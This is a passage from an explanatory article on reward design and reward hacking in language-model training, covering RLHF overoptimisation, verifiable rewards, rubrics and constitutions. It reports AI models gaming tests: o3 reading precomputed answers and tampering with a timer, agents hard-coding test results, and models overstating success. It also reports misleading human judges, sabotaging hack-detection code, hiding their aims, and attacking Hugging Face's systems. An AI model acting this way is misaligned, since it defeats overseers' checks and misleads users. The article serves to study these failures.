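Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score is 0.8 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, and falls back to 0 at 25. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

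Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger policy gained less from optimisation against the reward model because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

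Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimise. The experiment also treated the gold model as correct by definition, so it measured only the reward model's errors and left out the mistakes that human judges make.

### What later work added

The same curve describes methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

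Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the greatest possible improvement over the starting policy is

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula treats alignment as picking the best of many random draws. A larger K allows a choice among more responses, but M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the model assumes that they reveal nothing about any others.

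If p is 1 and K is large, increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The formula also implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Setting it lower wastes data, and setting it higher risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that the peak score grows slowly with more data is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected and reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy.

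### A small average error can hide a large one

A reward model can score well in testing and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose the starting policy writes an abusive response once in a million attempts. That response has a true reward of −5, but the reward model gives it 20. The reward model correctly scores every other response as 0.

The reward model's average error on the starting policy's responses is 25 divided by a million, or 0.000025. A test on 10,000 of these responses has a 1% chance of including the abusive one. But without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises this reward always writes the abusive response. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that response by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which raises its probability to 99.8%. With a weight of 2, the probability is about 2%.

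The test measures errors on the responses the policy wrote before training, and training changes which responses it writes. A low enough average error would solve the problem, but the average would have to be below one in a million to guarantee an error below 1 on the abusive response.

A learned reward that worked for one agent may also fail for another. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found this when they used learned rewards to train new agents from scratch. When an agent and its reward train together, new feedback can correct mistakes that affect that agent, but a new agent may behave in ways that nobody has judged.

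### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty discourages a policy from making rare responses common. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

Suppose a policy raises the probability of errors of at least t to 10/t, which adds about 10 to its average score. The KL divergence this requires depends on whether such errors originally had probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

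| Size of error (t) | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

When the errors in the learned reward have a heavy tail, a policy can exploit larger errors with less divergence from the starting policy. It can therefore reach any average score while staying almost identical to the starting policy and giving responses that are no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but think that training would more often produce other policies.

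Researchers tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. If a policy wrote the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so it could have missed worse cases.

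Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that the responses a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad, in which case light tails are not enough to make hard optimisation safe.

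Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but can create a new one. A stock-trading agent, for instance, would receive the same reward for all losses beyond the cap, so it would have no incentive to keep a very large loss from growing.

### When the judges are wrong

The simulated robot hand hovered in front of an object, and the person watching thought it was grasping the object. The reward model could have predicted that person's choices perfectly and still rewarded the hand for missing. More comparisons from the same camera would not have corrected this error, but a second camera might have.

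In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has a similar effect on people who judge text and code. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program. For the questions, the training reward came from a model of human judgements, either about this task or about chatbots in general. For the programs, it came from the two easiest software tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

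| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. Some trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and others wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. Training can produce this behaviour just by strengthening whatever wins approval, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The judges had little time and the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to careful experts or current systems.

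*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses judges who see only part of what an agent does. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 10 and cleaning it properly takes 4 units of time, for a total value of 6. Pushing the crumbs behind the toaster takes 1 unit and leaves the kitchen dirty, so its true value is −1. A judge who sees only a bare counter believes it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so RLHF favours hiding the crumbs, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, the agent wastes effort making a good impression, for example by wiping a clean counter in front of the camera. If the designer knows what the judge could not see, a program can sometimes correct for it and recover the true reward, but in other cases the judge's choices do not contain enough information.

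### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

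OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that the new reward used. If people tend to approve of flattery, flattery will raise both the reward and the trial result. The users may still have been right about what they liked. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

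OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up reward. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

### Could optimisation become catastrophic?

A flattering chatbot can be withdrawn, but Marklund and colleagues consider a far more capable agent, which knows its environment and chooses whatever policy leads to the outcomes that score highest on its proxy reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent does catastrophically badly unless the proxy contains enough information about the true reward. The result applies to both written and learned rewards because it doesn't depend on where the proxy came from.

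They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold s, which is no higher than the value of a policy chosen in ignorance. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world in pursuit of it. To stay above s, the proxy needs at least

D / p bits of information about the true reward

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability b, where b is the average true value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value.

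If s is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, and therefore at least 4 million comparisons, since each comparison supplies at most one bit. D is divided by p because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy must identify many safe outcomes in case most of them turn out to be unreachable.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both actions after discovering them, but could not list every such failure in advance. Fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might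 need millions or billions of safe outcomes.

These huge numbers depend heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. But the instruction "don't cause a blackout" rules out a vast number of outcomes in a few words. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But people's values also share features across very different outcomes, which neither version allows for.

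A reward model built from a pretrained language model also starts with a great deal of information about what people value, which counts towards the requirement even though no judge supplied it. The theorem therefore identifies a way for a highly capable agent to fail, but it does not show that any particular reward model contains too little information. It also assumes a fixed proxy and an agent that optimises outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may not optimise outcomes.

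They propose limiting the agent's capability. They prove that even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than a policy chosen in ignorance, if the agent optimises it gently enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The proof shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them. Limiting capability also gives up some of the benefits of a more capable agent, so they suggest studying agents that keep learning what people want as they act.

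### How well the remedies work

Collecting new comparisons is the most direct way to address the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and d is 4, the gold score rises from about 1.2 with one round to 4 with four rounds. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining the reward model can help even without new human judgements; in the PARED experiments, it largely stopped the policy from exploiting length. But if the judges who provide new comparisons repeat earlier mistakes, those mistakes will remain.

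Stopping early avoids the falling part of the curve, but a developer needs a measure other than the proxy to know when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a penalty limits the damage without repairing the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training on reasoning works without a penalty.

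Another approach is to train several reward models and use their lowest score for each response. If four models give a response 2 and a fifth mistakenly gives it 9, the response scores 2. But if all five learned from the same data that longer is better, they will all overrate long responses. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such *ensembles*, one of which, by Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors, concludes in its title that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

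None of these methods helps when the judges are wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading outputs with a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in Wen and colleagues' own study. More time and second opinions probably help, since groups of three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the same reading questions. But that much care is too expensive for every label in a large training set.

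## Where written criteria return: verifiable rewards, rubrics and principles

Some tasks do not need a human judge. A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution in a fraction of a second, and neither flattery nor length will change the result. Since late 2024, developers have returned to written rewards for such tasks. They also use written criteria for some tasks that no program can check.

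### A reward of 1 or 0

Lambert gives the example of a model that must add up all the prime numbers less than 20. The correct answer is 77. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the problem as follows:

1. The model writes several responses, each with its working and a final answer.
2. A program extracts the final answer, for example by looking for a box around it.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 if it is anything else.
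4. An algorithm such as GRPO makes the correct responses more likely, and training later returns to the same problem.

For a programming problem, the third step runs *unit tests*, which check that the code gives the right output for particular inputs.

A response that wrongly counts 1 as a prime reaches 78 and earns nothing. If it also adds incorrectly, it may reach 77 and earn the full reward, because the program checks only the final answer.

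### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a paper about a family of open models. They kept the usual RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a program that checks responses. About half of their 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems. The rest were instructions with checkable constraints, such as a minimum number of words. A correct response received a reward of 10, and an incorrect one received 0.

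This training came after DPO, so the table shows what it added to a model that had already learned from preferences.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.3% → 87.6% | 94.2% → 95.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.0% → 43.7% | 59.9% → 67.3% |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 87.2% → 85.5% | 85.5% → 86.7% |

Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier, and the verifiable reward worked better alone. But some runs of the smaller model still went too far, reaching 89.4% on GSM8K while getting worse on other tests. The KL penalty was weak compared with the reward. With a penalty weight of 0.05, raising accuracy from 60% to 90% would add 3 points of expected reward, enough to offset a KL divergence of 60.

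*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a much larger experiment. The researchers trained a base model without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than 5 million responses. Its accuracy on a 2024 competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%.

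The model's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. The researchers had not directly rewarded either behaviour. The reward-maximisation hypothesis predicts this kind of result, although the model had already been pretrained.

DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to correct this would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

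The resulting model, R1-Zero, had problems that the checks did not measure. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did less well at general writing. For the final R1 model, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. They also added reward models for helpfulness and safety, and trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

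OpenAI had already used verifiable rewards to train o1 in 2024, and other developers soon followed. By February 2026, Lambert was calling reinforcement learning "a load-bearing component of frontier model training". Many developers now remove the KL penalty from long reasoning runs, partly because they consider these rewards harder to overoptimise. They also often choose problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so that its attempts include both successes and failures.

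### Passing the test without doing the task

A check is still a proxy. An agent that can edit files and run commands, for example, has many ways to pass a set of tests without writing working software.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3. METR, an independent evaluator, asked the model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's code instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, whereas the boat in CoastRunners had no such knowledge of what its designers wanted.

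How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. METR suggests the model may have cheated more on research tasks because it could see the whole scoring function. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test results directly into their code on at most 2.1% of clearly specified problems, but on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones.

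Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of several prompts. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added, and in 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

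Anthropic's models have improved on one such measure, which uses coding problems with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such problems by altering the tests in existing benchmarks, so an agent that passes has almost certainly exploited the tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible problems, and on 20.0% when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

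Hidden tests can reveal failures that visible tests miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to build an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones checked the features in combination. Every frontier agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some of the gap may come from ordinary mistakes rather than attempts to exploit the tests.

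*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes more elaborate cases. The software company Cursor examined Claude Opus 4.8's work on a programming benchmark and judged that in 63% of its successes, the model had found a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

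Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. The cheating rates they report are also hard to compare, because researchers often design tasks to elicit cheating. Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. The research organisation Transluce found that nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined involved severe cases of a model overstating its success or weakening the user's checks.

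### When cheating spreads

Models usually earn no reward during these evaluations, so their cheating probably comes from habits they learned in earlier training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating.

Researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew a model could exploit. One cheat ended the test program early with an exit code that signalled success.

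The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Half of its responses to simple questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted in more complex tasks.

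Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, and more varied safety training helped. A third remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is following instructions when it cheats, so training does not strengthen a general tendency to break rules. Rogero cautions that researchers do not fully understand why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it.

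MacDiarmid and colleagues' results show that a flaw in a programming reward can affect behaviour that has little to do with programming. Their percentages do not measure how common this problem is in normal training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose exploitable tasks.

A developer might instead penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating in ways the monitor cannot detect, and suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the tests and then fixing the tests. VARL takes another approach and adds a second source of reward, based on human demonstrations.

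### Principles applied by a model

RLVR needs an answer that someone can verify, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out. No program can check whether a reply to a grieving user is kind. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, keeps the criteria in writing but has a language model apply them. The developer writes a short list of principles, called a *constitution*, and training has two stages:

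1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
2. A model compares pairs of answers according to a principle. Its choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

In the original experiments, the model still learned to be helpful from people's comparisons, but nobody labelled responses for harm. When the developer changes a principle, a model can produce new comparisons without further human work.

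Anyone can inspect a published constitution, but because the preference model is learned, reading the principles does not show exactly how the judge will apply them. In RLHF, the equivalent principles are implicit in thousands of labellers' choices. The researchers argue that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if they never state them.

Crowdworkers in the original study judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the method can make a model less helpful, and small models can get worse when they train on their own output.

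A constitution can also address problems that labellers may miss. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used written principles to stop models from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. They then tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles are both useful. A general principle covers situations its writer did not foresee, but leaves more to the judge's interpretation.

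Other developers have since written their own constitutions. The Swiss AI Initiative based the principles for its Apertus model on Swiss constitutional values. Anthropic now measures how well its models follow its constitution, and reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) stresses that people can inspect written principles, but describes Anthropic's approach as "private". Publishing a constitution lets people object to it without giving them a say in what it contains.

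### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, often with a weight for each. A model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for using plain language. A clear response that recommends water but does not mention doctors earns 7/10, or 0.7.

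*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, the correct answer. Rubrics can also improve on such a check. Some of the methods in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which would catch the response that reached 77 by making two mistakes. The survey also describes a study in which using verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either kind of reward alone.

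There is some evidence that rubrics can do better than reward models trained on preferences. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues drew up a checklist from each user's instruction and used it to score responses. Of the training methods they compared, including reward models, only the checklist method improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, with gains of 3 to 6 points on three of them. Most of these benchmarks test how well a model follows instructions, which suits a checklist. The result may not apply to poetry or humour, where good criteria are harder to write down.

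With a rubric, the criteria and weights are written down, and only the judge is learned. A developer can therefore see which criterion gave a response its points and check whether the judge was right. But the model can still exploit a gap in the list or a weakness in the judge. Each rubric also has to be written, often by another language model, which can introduce further errors.

A learned reward model can fail to capture even a simple aim. Rogero reports that OpenAI built one to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on this reward mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of their responses to train new models, which spread the behaviour further.

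### Rewards from the world

Constitutions and rubrics are used to judge a response before anyone has acted on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents for what happens afterwards. They say this era began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by practising with a program that checks proofs, as TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* explains. Outside mathematics, the reward would come from measurements. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal essay on the proposal, gives the example of a health agent that observes whether its user's sleep improves.

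Hours of sleep alone would be a poor goal, since an agent could increase them by recommending sedatives. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine many measurements into one reward, and adjusting the network based on the user's feedback. If the user complained of drowsiness, for example, the network could give less weight to hours slept. They argue that people could in this way correct a bad reward before it did serious harm.

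Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that the proposed rewards would produce an agent with no real concern for people, much like a sociopath. He thinks it matters little whether the agent deliberately pursues reward or has learned to regard such behaviour as right. User feedback may not solve this problem, because an agent can also earn good feedback by misleading or pressuring the user.

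Silver and Sutton's partial answer is that people would keep correcting the reward as the agent learned. This could work for mistakes that develop slowly and people can see. It would not help after an irreversible action, or if the agent had already influenced the people meant to correct it.

Byrnes is less worried about systems like o3, which get most of their behaviour from human text. In 2025 he expected companies to fix o3's dishonesty soon by ordinary debugging, since they could detect obvious cheating and train against it. The high rates in *BAITBENCH* suggest this has been harder than he expected. He is mainly concerned about future agents that learn almost everything from reinforcement learning. He thinks it may help to give them something like human social instincts, but does not claim to have a complete plan for this.

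### Matching the reward to the task

Many systems need more than one source of reward. A coding assistant can get a verifiable reward for working code and a learned reward for a clear explanation. Demonstrations can help when good work is hard to describe but examples of it are available. With only 500 demonstrations, a model trained with PARED, a method from Wiliński and colleagues, won 64.6% of comparisons with the original model, while one trained with ordinary fine-tuning won 57.9%. The table gives a starting point for each kind of task.

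| Kind of task | Example | Source of reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Mathematics problems, code with thorough tests | A program that checks the result | The model passes the check without solving the problem |
| Judged by comparison | Summaries, the tone of a reply | A reward model trained on people's choices | The model exploits the judges' weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery |
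| Best shown by demonstration | Driving style, writing for children | A reward inferred from good examples | The reward leaves out something the expert cared about, or treats a mistake as a goal |
| Contested | Political questions, when to refuse a request | Published principles or rubrics, written with the people affected | The writers impose their own view, or the judge misapplies the criteria |
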